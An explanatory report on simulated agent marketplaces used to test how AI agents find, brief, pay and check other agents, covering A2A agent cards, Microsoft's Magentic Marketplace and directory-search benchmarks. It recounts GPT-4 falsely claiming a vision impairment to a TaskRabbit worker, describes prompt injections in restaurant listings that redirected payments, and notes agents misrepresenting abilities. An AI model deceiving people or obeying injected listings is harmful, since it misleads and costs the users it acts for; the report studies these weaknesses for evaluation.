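# Simulated Agent Marketplaces for Testing How AI Agents Delegate

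## What is being tested, and why in a simulated marketplace?

A simulated agent marketplace is a closed test environment in which an AI agent can look up other agents, send them work and pay them for it. The tester supplies the directory, the agents for hire, the message channel and a ledger of pretend money. The agent under test decides when to hand over work and to whom. Researchers build these environments because agents can now hire one another over the internet, and testing an agent on a task by itself shows little about how well it would hire others.

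An AI agent, in this sense, is a program in which a language model works toward a goal over many steps. It picks an action, such as running some code or opening a web page, reads the result and picks the next action. The agent under test is the *delegator*. A *remote agent* is one that someone else runs and that accepts tasks over a network and returns results. To find one, the delegator searches an *agent directory*, or registry, which works much like a trade directory. Each entry is an *agent card*, a machine-readable description that gives the agent's name, skills, address and terms. Here is a short invented card, cut down to the five fields that Google Cloud's *AgentCard* marks as required:

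```json
{
  "name": "Kurrent Desk",
  "description": "Reads old German handwriting and translates it into English. 2 credits per page.",
  "version": "1.2.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "url": "kurrentdesk.example:50051",
      "protocolBinding": "GRPC",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    }
  ],
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "read-letters",
      "name": "Letters and diaries",
      "description": "Transcribes and translates scanned pages, 1800 to 1945.",
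      "tags": ["handwriting", "german", "translation"]
    }
  ]
}
```

The card's format comes from the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that Google launched in April 2025 so that agents from different companies could pass work to each other without custom code for every pairing. The delegator, called the client in A2A documents, fetches the card, usually from a fixed location on the remote agent's own web domain. It then logs in by one of the methods listed on the card and sends a message. The remote agent either answers at once or opens a task with its own identifier and a state, such as submitted, working, input required, completed, failed or rejected. Results come back as documents or data. A2A Protocol's *Key Concepts in A2A* describes the remote agent as "opaque", meaning that the delegator doesn't need to know about its memory, tools or inner workings. Version 1.0 came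 out in March 2026. In August the protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support it. According to Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026), the stable version as of November 2026 was 1.0.1, and 1.1 was a release candidate.

A2A leaves out a lot that a buyer would want. The main card fields that Rijo lists include none for price, which is why Kurrent Desk's rate is in its free-text description. The protocol also sets no standard interface for directories. Owners can sign their cards, but a signature proves only that nobody has altered the owner's text since, not that the text is true. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, points out that other agents read the skills field when they decide where to send work, so the sample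 requests in it are "closer to product copy than to documentation". *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, by the catalogue site APIs.io, lists 421 providers with a card at the standard location and finds that only 258 of them, about 61%, have cards that conform to the specification.

### Hiring, compared with other ways of getting help

An agent can get help without hiring anyone. It can call a tool, such as a calculator or a stock database, which takes a defined input and returns a defined output. It can also start a subagent, such as a second copy of itself with a narrower task. The same owner then runs both agents and can inspect them.

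A remote agent has its own owner and decides how to do the job. Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, give the example of a restaurant's agent that urgently needs an ingredient. It checks the stock with a tool, then contacts a supplier's agent, which can quote a price, discuss the order over several turns and propose a substitute if the item has run out. The distinction between a tool and a remote agent is not always sharp, and Jones and Blount base it on the kind of interaction, regardless of the underlying code. The same system may be a tool to some callers and a remote agent to others.

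In practice, a delegator's options differ in how much it can know about the agent that will do the work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes four options for an agent with a task: do it alone, delegate to a subagent whose abilities are fully known, delegate to an outside agent that has already earned some trust, or try an outside agent for the first time. Each option has a different expected cost and level of confidence. A simulated marketplace mostly tests the last option, because a delegator new to the marketplace hasn't worked with any of the agents there.

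Delegation can also raise what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which someone hands a task to another party whose motives differ from their own and who may withhold information or cut corners. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda of this kind, but they expect that to change in economies where agents act for many different people and firms. The problem can arise even without a hidden agenda, since an owner who is paid by the page has a reason to build an agent that produces pages quickly.

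### Five decisions

Tomašev and colleagues define delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does what, together with a transfer of authority and responsibility. For testing, we can divide it into five decisions: whether to delegate, whom to choose, what to send, what to pay, and whether to accept the result. Suppose a user has inherited forty pages of family letters in Kurrent, the old German handwriting, and asks an assistant agent for an English version, allowing it to spend 100 credits.

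The assistant tries a page and can read perhaps half the words. It should conclude that it needs help, but to do that it must judge its own ability accurately, and Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. An overconfident agent will produce forty pages of fluent guesswork, while one that underrates itself will spend the user's credits on jobs it could have done alone.

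The delegator now has to choose an agent. It searches the directory and finds Kurrent Desk at 2 credits a page and a second agent that offers "all documents, all languages" at half a credit. Neither card proves the agent's skill. The delegator could look for reviews, if the directory has any, or send both agents the same page as a trial.

The delegator has to decide what to send. It must include the scans, and a list of family names and villages would help with the hard words, but it should leave out the bank statement in the same folder. Tomašev and colleagues note more generally that tasks needing a lot of context expose more private information. The delegator also has to give complete instructions. If it doesn't ask for a German transcription alongside the English, nobody can later check one against the other.

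Kurrent Desk would charge 80 credits for the whole job and its rival 20, so either fits the budget. The delegator also has to judge whether the extra 60 credits would buy enough extra accuracy, and whether to pay up front or ten pages at a time. Payment protocols can carry proof that the user authorised the purchase, but the buyer still has to decide whether it is worth the price.

When the work comes back, the task's state is "completed", which means only that the remote agent has finished. The delegator could not read most of the letters, so it is badly placed to judge the translation. It can check that names and dates are consistent across the letters, compare the result with the half-page it managed to read, or pay the second agent to transcribe two pages independently. Tomašev and colleagues argue that when results are hard to verify, the buyer needs either a highly trusted agent or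 expensive oversight. Software that must pass a set of tests is much easier to buy from an unfamiliar agent because the buyer can run the tests.

A mistake at any of these points can make the task fail, and a pass-or-fail score does not show where the mistake was. A delegator that hires a good agent but sends it the wrong scans gets the same failing score as one that hires a fraudulent agent.

### Markets that already exist

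Agents can already make such hires for real money. The cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened a marketplace called OKX AI in the summer of 2026, according to a June 30 report by Ramesh (2026), *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*. Agents there hire one another, pay in stablecoins (digital tokens whose value tracks an ordinary currency) and build reputations they can take elsewhere. Fifty service providers took part in a closed trial beforehand, according to The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents*. Among the early sellers, CertiK checks the security of a crypto wallet or token before another agent trades with it, and CoinAnk sells market data by the query. Another company, GenLayer, supplies a system for settling disputes.

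A smaller market, market.near.ai, works like a freelance job board that pays in the cryptocurrency NEAR. In one completed listing, *Write blog post*, growth_hacker offered 20 NEAR for an article of 2,000 to 3,000 words on agent marketplaces and drew 12 bids. According to the listing, the market has 494 agents, about 2,000 jobs and 12,000 NEAR in payments, though these are the poster's own figures. Other platforms leave the hiring to people. On Agentalent.ai, from the software company monday.com, businesses post roles and pick agents to fill them. The platform checks the agents' capabilities first, but according to TechRadar's *AI's got Talent*, it is unclear how rigorous those checks are.

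None of this is a large open market in which agents routinely hire strangers. The Agentic AI Foundation's most detailed example of A2A in use is Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, which passes long-running tasks to agents inside other companies' apps. WeChat is among the first big apps to join, and the companies involved have agreed to work together. A simulated marketplace therefore tests a skill that is somewhat ahead of common practice.

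### Why evaluators care

People who evaluate AI systems want to know what a system can get done, partly to judge what harm it could do. They usually give an agent a task and some tools and count how often it succeeds. That count may understate what the agent could get done if it could also pay a specialist.

This concern predates the protocols. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a pre-release test by the Alignment Research Center in which GPT-4 messaged a worker on the gig platform TaskRabbit for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model falsely claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the answer.

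RentAHuman, which launched in February 2026, is a business built on AI agents hiring humans for physical jobs. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing there, but the company's profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator mentions live projects, including an AI-managed laundromat.

Some invented numbers show how much a solo test could miss. Say that an agent succeeds at a kind of task 30% of the time alone, and that the directory holds one specialist that succeeds 90% of the time and one dud that succeeds 20% of the time. If the agent always delegates, picks the specialist four times in five and passes on whatever comes back, its success rate with the market is

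0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%.

The difference from its solo rate, 46 percentage points, is its *delegation gain*. If the agent picks at random between the two, its rate falls to 55% and the gain to 25 points. If the dud has the more persuasive card and the agent always picks it, the rate is 20% and the gain is −10 points. The size of the gain, and even its sign, depends on how well the agent chooses, so an evaluator can't predict the agent's rate with outside help by adding a fixed amount to its solo rate.

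Evaluators mostly want to know what happens when nobody supervises each step. An agent that can find, brief, pay and check a specialist without a person's help can finish jobs that would otherwise stall until a person stepped in. This matters to evaluators even though the specialist, which the user could have hired directly, may deserve the credit for the work. Responsibility is also a concern. Tomašev and colleagues warn that as chains of delegation grow longer, a harm that depends on context can pass down them, because each agent sees a request that looks acceptable and carries it out without asking what it is for.

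### Why a closed imitation

Researchers already use simulated marketplaces to study other questions. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* uses one called *AI-Work*, where agents bid on jobs, train new skills and compete over time, and reports patterns familiar from human labour markets. The paper focuses on the workers and the market as a whole rather than on the buyer, whose behaviour is the subject of a delegation test.

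Testers have three reasons to keep that buyer inside a closed environment, even though this makes the test less realistic. The first is to protect outsiders. The TaskRabbit worker had not agreed to be lied to by a machine, and a delegator on a live market could also leak private files, waste real money or pass a dangerous task to someone who carries it out. The second is repeatability. *Agent Discovery in Internet of Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes networks in which agents frequently join, leave and change what they can do, so the market might change between two runs of the same trial. In a closed copy, the tester can reset the directory and give every delegator the same choices. The third is that the tester can know which agent the delegator should have chosen. On a live market nobody can say for certain which agent would have done the letters best, but a tester who supplies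 the agents can set or measure each one's success rate beforehand and then check whether the delegator found the best one.

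## What parts does a simulated marketplace need, and how does a trial run?

A simulated marketplace has agents on both sides, a server that connects them, a fixed set of actions, a searchable directory and a ledger. The tester also has to write data on what each buyer needs and each seller offers, and choose a rule for scoring the result. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source version from Microsoft in which AI agents order Mexican food and book home-improvement contractors for invented customers. It tests shopping rather than the delegation of work, but a shopping agent has to search a directory, question strangers, compare offers and pay, much as a delegator does.

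### The server and its actions

Each customer in Magentic Marketplace has an assistant agent, which fills the delegator's role. Each business has a service agent, a stand-in that the tester supplies. The agents are separate programs that connect to a central server over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. Every search, message and payment goes through that server, so the tester gets a complete record.

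The server has three endpoints, which are addresses that each accept one kind of request. An agent joins by sending its name and a description of its services to the *register* endpoint, which returns a token that the agent must attach to its later actions. The *protocol* endpoint returns a list of the available actions and the format for each. The agent does everything else through the *action* endpoint. Bansal and colleagues kept the number of endpoints small so that the market would be easy to extend. If a tester adds refunds or reviews, the new action appears in the *protocol* list and older agents keep working.

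Agents can take five actions: search, send a text message, send an order proposal, send a payment, and receive waiting messages. A proposal lists items, quantities and prices. A payment names the proposal it accepts, and the server logs it without moving real money. Only assistants can search and pay, and only service agents can propose an order, so a restaurant has to wait until a customer's assistant writes to it. This suits a test of the buyer because every deal starts with a choice by the agent under test.

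The two kinds of agent also run differently. According to the *Agents* page of Microsoft's documentation for the software, the assistant's language model picks one action at each step and the program carries it out. A service agent checks for messages and answers any it finds. If there are none, it waits a set interval before checking again. The order in which offers reach a customer can therefore depend on timing unrelated to the food.

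Microsoft's *Platform* lists three database tables that the server fills during a run. One lists the registered agents, another records every action, and the third records how the agents made decisions, including their exchanges with the language model. The third table helps the tester find out where a trial went wrong. If an assistant buys the wrong meal, the tester can check whether it searched badly, didn't ask about a requirement or ignored the answer.

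In *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated market where agents buy and sell goods such as phones and cameras for their users, the platform records who owns each item and its condition, so a tester can compare an agent's messages with the facts. The researchers also saved three markets partway through and restarted each with five different models under three sets of instructions, which gave 45 runs with matched starting points.

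### Customers, restaurants and prices

Bansal and colleagues used only synthetic data. They started with a list of menu items, each with an average price and a spread around it. They assigned each customer an order of one to three items and one or two further requirements, such as outdoor seating or live music. No customer's order was a subset of another's, so an offer that exactly fitted one customer could not satisfy another.

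They then built several businesses around each customer. Each business sold the items the customer wanted, along with some others, at its own randomly drawn prices, but only some of the businesses had the amenities the customer wanted. A language model wrote the names, descriptions and requests. The small market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the medium one has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

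With this method, the tester knows which businesses meet all of each customer's requirements and which of those is cheapest, but the agents don't. A search returns only names and descriptions, so an assistant has to ask about menus, prices and amenities. The service agents don't know how much a customer is willing to pay.

### One trial, message by message

One sample customer, Alice Babel, wants a Crispy Flautas Plate at a place with outdoor seating and live music. Suppose the plate costs $10 on average in this market and three restaurants, invented for this example, sell it. El Patio charges $9 and has both amenities. Casa Luna charges $7 but has no live music. Tres Soles charges $8 and has both amenities, but is slow to answer.

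The trial begins when the agents register. Alice's assistant fetches the list of actions and searches for "crispy flautas". The server returns the three restaurants, and the assistant sends each a text message asking about the dish, the seating and the music.

Casa Luna's agent finds the message first and replies with a proposal for one plate at $7. The proposal form has no field for amenities, so the offer looks complete. The assistant asks again about the music, and Casa Luna's agent replies that there is none. El Patio's agent then confirms both amenities and sends a proposal at $9. The assistant sends a payment that refers to El Patio's proposal, the server returns a transaction number, and El Patio's agent confirms the simulated order. Tres Soles's proposal at $8 arrives after that, too late to affect the choice.

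The tester can now score the purchase. The formula is

utility = value × fit − price.

Fit is 1 if the transaction includes every required item and amenity, and 0 otherwise. Value is what meeting the whole need is worth to the customer, which Bansal and colleagues set at twice the average price of the items wanted. They chose this multiple so that, at the average price, the customer's gain after paying equals the restaurant's revenue. The assistant is given the average price and told to maximise utility by finding the cheapest business that meets every requirement.

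Alice's value is therefore $20. El Patio's meal gives her a score of 20 × 1 − 9 = 11. If the assistant had accepted Casa Luna's offer, her score would have been 20 × 0 − 7 = −7, because in this model a meal without live music is worth nothing to her and she would still have paid for it. Buying nothing would have scored zero. The study's main measure, *consumer welfare*, is the sum of all customers' scores.

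The all-or-nothing rule makes scoring exact but harsh, since a real Alice might be happy with cheap flautas and no band. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a web article about the same experiments, the researchers say they don't regard the set-up as definitive and encourage others to add more nuanced requests and measures.

### What the welfare scores showed

A welfare total is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Bansal and colleagues worked out what four simple rules would achieve, each with access to different information. For Alice's three restaurants, the rules give these results:

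| Rule | Information used | Restaurant | Alice's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Menus | Any of the three | 5.33 on average |
| Cheapest | Menus and prices | Casa Luna | −7 |
| Random choice | Menus and amenities | El Patio or Tres Soles | 11.50 on average |
| Cheapest full match | Everything | Tres Soles | 12 |

The last rule gives the best possible score. The agents worked under two search conditions. With *perfect search*, the assistant received the three best-matching businesses at the start. With *lexical search*, which matches words, it had to write its own queries and page through lists of ten. Comparing the two shows how much welfare the agents lost because of poor search results rather than poor questions or choices.

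The models date from 2024 and 2025 and newer ones have since replaced them, so the results are historical. With perfect search, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible welfare. With lexical search, all the proprietary models did worse but still beat the first two rules in the table. The second rule is fairly easy to beat, as Alice's −7 suggests, because a buyer who looks only at price will often pay for something useless. Random choice among businesses that met every requirement was harder to beat, and the agents did so only with perfect search.

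Some failures had little to do with choosing. Qwen3-14b, a medium-sized open model, did badly under both conditions, and Bansal and colleagues read seven of its trials to find out why. It stopped before paying, bought far too much without comparing anything, and sometimes criticised its own wrong actions while carrying them out. A model can therefore score low in a simulated marketplace simply because it couldn't operate the market.

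Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 lowered welfare in the larger restaurant market by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more than a hundred, according to Microsoft, but its welfare still fell from about 1,700 to 1,350. Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that did not sell what the customer wanted.

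Bansal and colleagues call this a paradox of choice but suspect it comes partly from their own design. Conversations with unsuitable businesses fill the model's working memory and bring in poor early offers, which the agents tend to accept. The data may also contribute, because the researchers built at most three of the hundred businesses in the results around that customer and the rest around other people's orders. A directory with thirty good restaurants might not have the same effect.

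### False claims and first offers

The researchers also tested whether a business could win customers by lying in its description. They compared five tactics with an honest description. Three were familiar from advertising: fake awards, fake popularity and warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants. The other two were prompt injections, text written to look like instructions to the agent. The milder one was an instruction to always pick a certain restaurant, and the stronger one was an emergency announcement with a claim that the FBI was investigating competitors.

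The tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them but was somewhat vulnerable to the stronger injection. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, the injections often redirected every payment to the dishonest business. GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b were also swayed by fake awards and fake popularity. The wording of the directory entries is therefore part of a delegation test, and a tester who writes only honest entries will not find this weakness.

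The most consistent result Bansal and colleagues report is that models favored the first offer to arrive. The order in which businesses appeared in the search results made little difference to the leading models. The first proposal won between 60% and 100% of the time, and the third almost never won. In Microsoft's breakdown, GPT-4o took the first proposal every time, Sonnet 4.5 in 93.3% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 86.7% and GPT-OSS-20b in 80%. These shares are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 purchases per model, enough to show a strong habit but too few to rank the models by it.

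A customer loses nothing by taking the first offer if the competing offers are equally good. But in Alice's trial, taking the first offer would have meant paying Casa Luna and scoring −7. Bansal and colleagues point out that if buyers always took the first offer, a business would gain more from answering faster than from improving what it sells.

### Do newer models still do this?

No rerun of these experiments on models from 2026 appears to have been published, but several newer studies cover parts of the question. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models thousands of choices between New York hotels and swapped the order of the options. Five models, all small or older ones such as Llama 3.1 8B, picked the first-listed hotel at least 88% of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, responded to the hotels' features. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports a milder preference for the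 first-listed option among AI shoppers, which chose it in 56.3% of 14,976 trials.

Both studies examine list order when all the options are visible. Neither measures the separate problem of an assistant paying for the first proposal before the alternatives arrive.

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* comes closer, with a buyer agent that haggles with one seller agent over one product for up to ten rounds. The seller's opening price is always above the most that the user would pay, so accepting it is always a mistake. The buyer's score is the share of the available gain that it secures for the user, from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always closed the deal but scored at or near zero. In 95% of tasks, GPT-4.1 neither gathered information nor pushed back. The three newer models negotiated diligently in about 90% of tasks and still ended up with a poor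 price.

Models show a similar tendency as sellers. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), GPT-5.1 with high reasoning closed 68.0% of its deals but captured little of the available surplus, which the researchers attribute to a passive style that favours concessions. So newer models may well have stopped accepting the first offer, but they still close deals much more easily than they negotiate good terms.

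### What the design leaves out

Bansal and colleagues studied static markets, in which no agent learned from earlier purchases and no business built a reputation. Other testbeds let the market change. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026), six models competed for customers over 100 steps before the researchers added a seventh. When the added model was a version of Qwen3, the market shares of the middle and lower-ranked models became almost indistinguishable. The models' scores on ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed this.

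Another objection, from *Agentic Commerce World* (2026), is that market simulations of this kind, including Microsoft's, don't connect the agents' decisions to checks on authority, such as whether the user had approved the purchase, or to effects that last after the deal.

The assistants also have unusually good information about their customers. Alice's assistant receives her requirements in full, but a real user may not spell them out. For Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees chatted briefly with Claude about their reading tastes, then sent agents to trade books for them. An agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their owners, and less because of how they traded.

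### From buying meals to delegating work

A trial in Magentic Marketplace ends when the assistant pays. The meal's quality is not evaluated, because the data file already determines whether the order fits the request. Delegated work is different because the remote agent returns a result that may be wrong. Of the five decisions in delegation, Magentic Marketplace mostly tests the choice of seller and the price. The assistant cannot cook, so it never has to decide whether it needs help, and it receives no work that it could reject.

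A testbed for delegation needs stand-ins that carry out tasks and a *grader*, a program or person that checks what they return. If the task is to transcribe forty pages of old German letters, the tester could have an expert's transcription and count the errors in each stand-in's version. The delegator must not see the expert's transcription. The delegator also needs the tools to attempt the job alone, or the test cannot show whether it was right to ask for help.

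The utility formula still works if fit comes from the grader. Say that a correct translation is worth 200 credits to the user, that Kurrent Desk charges 80 and passes the grader 90% of the time, and that its rival charges 20 and passes 20% of the time. The expected utilities are

Kurrent Desk: 200 × 0.9 − 80 = 100

Rival: 200 × 0.2 − 20 = 20.

The rival is never the best choice at these prices, so a delegator that looks only for the lowest price would choose wrongly every time. The user does better to hire nobody if a correct translation is worth less than about 89 credits, and to hire Kurrent Desk if it is worth more.

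Some newer testbeds include real work. In *Diagon* (2026), agents post tasks, others bid for them, and the winner chooses a model and instructs it to do the job. The agent that posted the task reviews the result and decides how much of the winning bid to pay, from half to all of it. A benchmark's pass criterion separately determines whether the work succeeded. A tester can compare the payment with the benchmark result to see whether an agent pays in full for work that fails or underpays for work that passes.

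When the task is software, tests can grade the work. *MarketBench* (2026) asks six models to judge how well they would do on 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real programming problems that come with tests. In a separate experiment, the researchers assigned work according to the agents' own estimates. The system gained from having different agents available, but the agents' poor knowledge of their own abilities limited its performance. A delegator that asks each candidate how good it is would have the same problem.

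Running every stand-in in every trial is expensive, and the same stand-in may succeed one day and fail the next. *Toolflation* (2026) avoids both problems in a market where buyer agents choose among tools. The session ends when the buyer calls a tool, and the researchers look up in a table whether that tool would have answered the question, so the same choice always gives the same result. They also shuffle the list of tools for each question, replace the tools' names with random codes and tell buyers that all the prices are equal, so that only the descriptions can guide the choice.

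A *skill table*, the tester's record of each stand-in's true success rate on each kind of task, can serve the same purpose in a delegation test. But if the session ends when the delegator chooses an agent, it tests only that choice. To test whether the delegator also briefs the agent well and notices bad work, the tester needs the stand-in to return something. The tester then needs to grade twice, once when the stand-in returns its work and again when the delegator gives the user the final answer. If Kurrent Desk returns a faulty translation and the user receives a correct one, the delegator must have caught the error and had it fixed, which a single grade at the end would not show.

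## How is an agent directory imitated, and what does it test?

A tester can build a mock directory by copying a real catalogue as it stood on one date, or by generating agent cards to a plan. A copy has the overlapping skills and patchy descriptions of a real market, but the tester has to run its agents to find out which are any good. With generated cards, the tester decides beforehand which agent is right for each request, but the cards are tidier than real ones and may have no working agent behind them. Both kinds of directory test whether a delegator, or the search engine it relies on, can find a suitable agent among many descriptions.

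### Copying a real catalogue

*AgentSearchBench* (Wu, Mammadli and colleagues, 2026) contains 9,759 agents copied from three public catalogues: OpenAI's GPT Store, Google Cloud Marketplace and the AgentAI Platform. The catalogues describe agents differently, so the researchers put every entry into one format, with fields for identity, skills, instructions for use and practical terms such as price. Software can run 7,867 of the agents, and the rest are descriptions only.

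To create tasks, the researchers had GPT-5.2 read the agents' documentation and write matching requests, which produced 2,952 task queries. One is a request for a mind map of a particular *Nature* article, for a graduate student preparing a briefing. Of the queries, 500 combine several jobs, such as a two-week productivity plan, a Mediterranean meal plan and a week of English lessons. The benchmark also has 259 broader task descriptions, such as "Monitor, summarize, and compare news and web sources." Such descriptions are too vague for any agent to carry out, so the researchers tied each one to about ten concrete queries and averaged an agent's results across them.

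Wu and colleagues ran the agents to find out which were suitable. For each query, they used a blend of three search methods to pick 20 agents, and a language model graded the agents' responses from 1 to 5. An agent that scored 4 or 5 counted as relevant. The researchers dropped queries on which every agent succeeded or every agent failed, because those queries can't distinguish a good search from a bad one. The whole process took 66,740 runs.

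A test takes much less work to build if nothing in the directory has to be run. In *Adapting Embedding Models for Agent Capability Retrieval*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) copied 50 skill packages from a marketplace called ClawHub. A skill package is a set of instructions that a language model can load for a particular job. GPT-5.4 wrote 20 requests for each package, and the right answer to each request was the package it was written for. Because the packages are never run, a search method can get full marks even if none of them work.

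AgentSearchBench has the same problem to a small degree. When an agent succeeds at something its documentation doesn't mention, Wu and colleagues give it only partial credit because they consider such successes less reliable. A tester who wants a skill table should give full credit, since the table has to record how often an agent succeeds, regardless of how well its owner described it.

### Scoring a ranked list

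A search returns a ranked list, and the usual score for one is *NDCG*, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain. Every suitable agent on the list earns credit, and the credit shrinks further down. At position *i* it is

1 / log₂(*i* + 1).

NDCG is the total credit divided by the highest total possible for any list. Suppose the assistant with the old German letters searches a directory and gets five agents. Only the second and fourth can read the handwriting, and no other agent in the directory can.

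| Position | Suitable? | Weight | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 1.000 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.631 | 0.631 |
| 3 | No | 0.500 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.431 | 0.431 |
| 5 | No | 0.387 | 0 |

The list scores 1.062. The best possible list has the two suitable agents at the top and scores 1 + 0.631 = 1.631, so the NDCG is 1.062 / 1.631 = 0.65, or 65 on the 0-to-100 scale that Wu and colleagues use. "NDCG at rank 5" counts only the first five places. A partly suitable agent's weight is multiplied by a fraction instead of by 1 or 0.

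### How well does searching the descriptions work?

Wu and colleagues compared 13 search methods. In the results labelled rank 5, the best scores were 37.5 on task queries and 23.1 on broad descriptions. The label is probably a mistake, because the NDCG in every row is identical to the precision (the share of listed agents that are suitable), and the two measures are bound to match only when the list has a single entry. So 37.5 most likely means that the top result was suitable for 37.5% of task queries. The real scores at rank 5 would then be the ones published for rank 10, which are 31.7 for task queries and 20.1 for broad descriptions. On either reading, the methods did poorly, especially on broad descriptions.

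Requests with several parts were harder still. The best method's top 20 results included a suitable agent for every part of the job on 57.5% of task queries. For the broad descriptions, the list had to cover all the associated queries, and no method's list did so more than 3.4% of the time.

In a second test, each method had to rank 20 agents that had already done well. The best NDCG at rank 5 was 64.6 on queries and 64.7 on descriptions. These scores are easy to misread without a random baseline, because a random order already scored 51.0 and 48.3, respectively. Reading the agents' descriptions therefore added about 14 to 16 points over that baseline.

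These scores all measure search engines. A delegator that uses a search engine can hire badly because of the engine's mistakes. Similarly, the shopping agents in Magentic Marketplace did worse when they had to search for restaurants themselves. A tester should therefore record whether the search results included a suitable agent before blaming the delegator for a bad hire.

### Do trial runs help?

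If descriptions are a weak guide, a buyer could try the candidates out. Wu and colleagues had a language model write a short test request for each of 100 task descriptions, ran the candidates on it, and used ratings of their answers to help rank them. Three of the four ranking methods gained only 0.2 to 1.0 points at rank 5, and the fourth, which used GPT-5.2 and started with the highest score, lost 1.7. The paper nevertheless describes the improvement as substantial. Trials helped most when the candidates' answers differed a lot in quality, which makes sense because a buyer can't use a test that every candidate passes to choose between them.

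Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues (2025), in *AgentHub*, got a more discouraging result from a small planned directory. They ran eight live agents in four pairs with overlapping skills and wrote 24 requests that more than one agent could plausibly handle. Text search alone ranked the intended agent first 83.3% of the time and took about half a second. When the system also interviewed the leading candidates, the intended agent came first only 73.6% of the time and a search took 101 seconds. With interviews, though, the intended agent made the top three slightly more often, 98.6% of the time against 95.8%.

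The answer key may explain part of the drop. Pautsch and colleagues chose the correct agent for each task based on what the agents were designed to do, so picking a different agent would have counted as an error even if an interview showed that it was better at the task. They also noticed agents misrepresenting their abilities to get picked, and an interview gives such agents another chance to do so.

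Neither study rules out a better kind of trial. In AgentSearchBench, the model that rated the trial answers had no answer key, so a fluent wrong answer could have earned a high rating. In *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, Mittal (2026) recommends giving candidates a task whose answer the buyer already knows. For example, the assistant with the German letters could send each candidate the half-page it had managed to read.

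### How far can the answer key be trusted?

AgentSearchBench depends on a language model's grades, so Wu and colleagues checked 500 of them against three annotators with PhD-level training in AI. The model and the annotators agreed 96.7% of the time on whether an agent had succeeded. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model is therefore a good substitute for a careful human reader, although such a reader can also miss a confidently stated mistake in an unfamiliar subject.

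The limit of 20 agents per query is a bigger worry. Only about one in 390 of the agents that could have run is tested, and the untested ones all count as unsuitable. In the five-item example, if the agent in first place could read the handwriting but was not among the 20, the list would score 0.65 when it should get 0.97.

The 20-agent limit may also favour the three methods that chose which agents to run. These were BM25, which matches words; BGE, which compares meanings; and ToolRet, which was trained to find software tools. All three were also tested, and on task queries they came third, fourth and first respectively. They may simply be good, or they may have had an advantage because the agents they rank highly were more likely to be run. Running a random sample of the other agents would show how many suitable ones the researchers missed.

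*Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (Kanoulas, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that graded every candidate in a directory. It was part of TREC, a long-running series of public tests of search technology. The track simulated 1,131 experts by giving one language model a different collection of web pages for each. The directory had no cards, so contestants had to rank the experts from records of their past answers. GPT-5 then compared every expert's answer to each test question with a reference answer. Grading every expert removed the bias that comes from grading only some, but the test was small. Only 37 questions had reference answers, and only 16 of those received a relevant answer from any expert. One team did better by searching the individual past answers than by merging them into a single profile of each expert, which suggests that even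 an honest summary loses useful detail.

The wording of the requests can also distort the scores. GPT-5.2 wrote AgentSearchBench's queries from the agents' documentation, so the two are likely to share words. Wu and colleagues also tried 200 real tasks from Humanity's Last Exam, a test made up of very hard academic questions, and from an existing set of financial research questions. On the generated single-agent queries, BM25 and ToolRet each put a suitable agent first about a third of the time. On the real tasks, ToolRet did so about a quarter of the time, while BM25 fell to 4% on the academic questions and 6% on the financial ones. Wu and colleagues point out that the directory may have no suitable agent for a real task, but that would lower both methods' scores and doesn't explain why BM25, which relies on matching words, fell so much further.

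A copied directory can also go out of date while a test is still in use, because the owner of a live agent may switch it to another model while its copied card stays the same. Wu and colleagues have released more than 60,000 of the agents' recorded responses, which testers can use to build stand-ins that always return the same work.

### Generating cards to a plan

SSR-AgentBench, introduced in *SSR* (Maldonado Cárdenas, Astudillo and da Fonseca, 2026), has 1,000 generated agent cards covering 144 skills in 24 fields. Of these, 850 are base cards and 150 are near-copies, or "capability twins". A twin has the same field and specialty as its original but differs in practical details that a request may mention. For instance, two translation agents might both read old German handwriting, but only one could return the result as a spreadsheet. Each of the 250 requests has exactly one card that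 meets all its requirements, so a delegator that considers only the general subject can easily pick the wrong twin.

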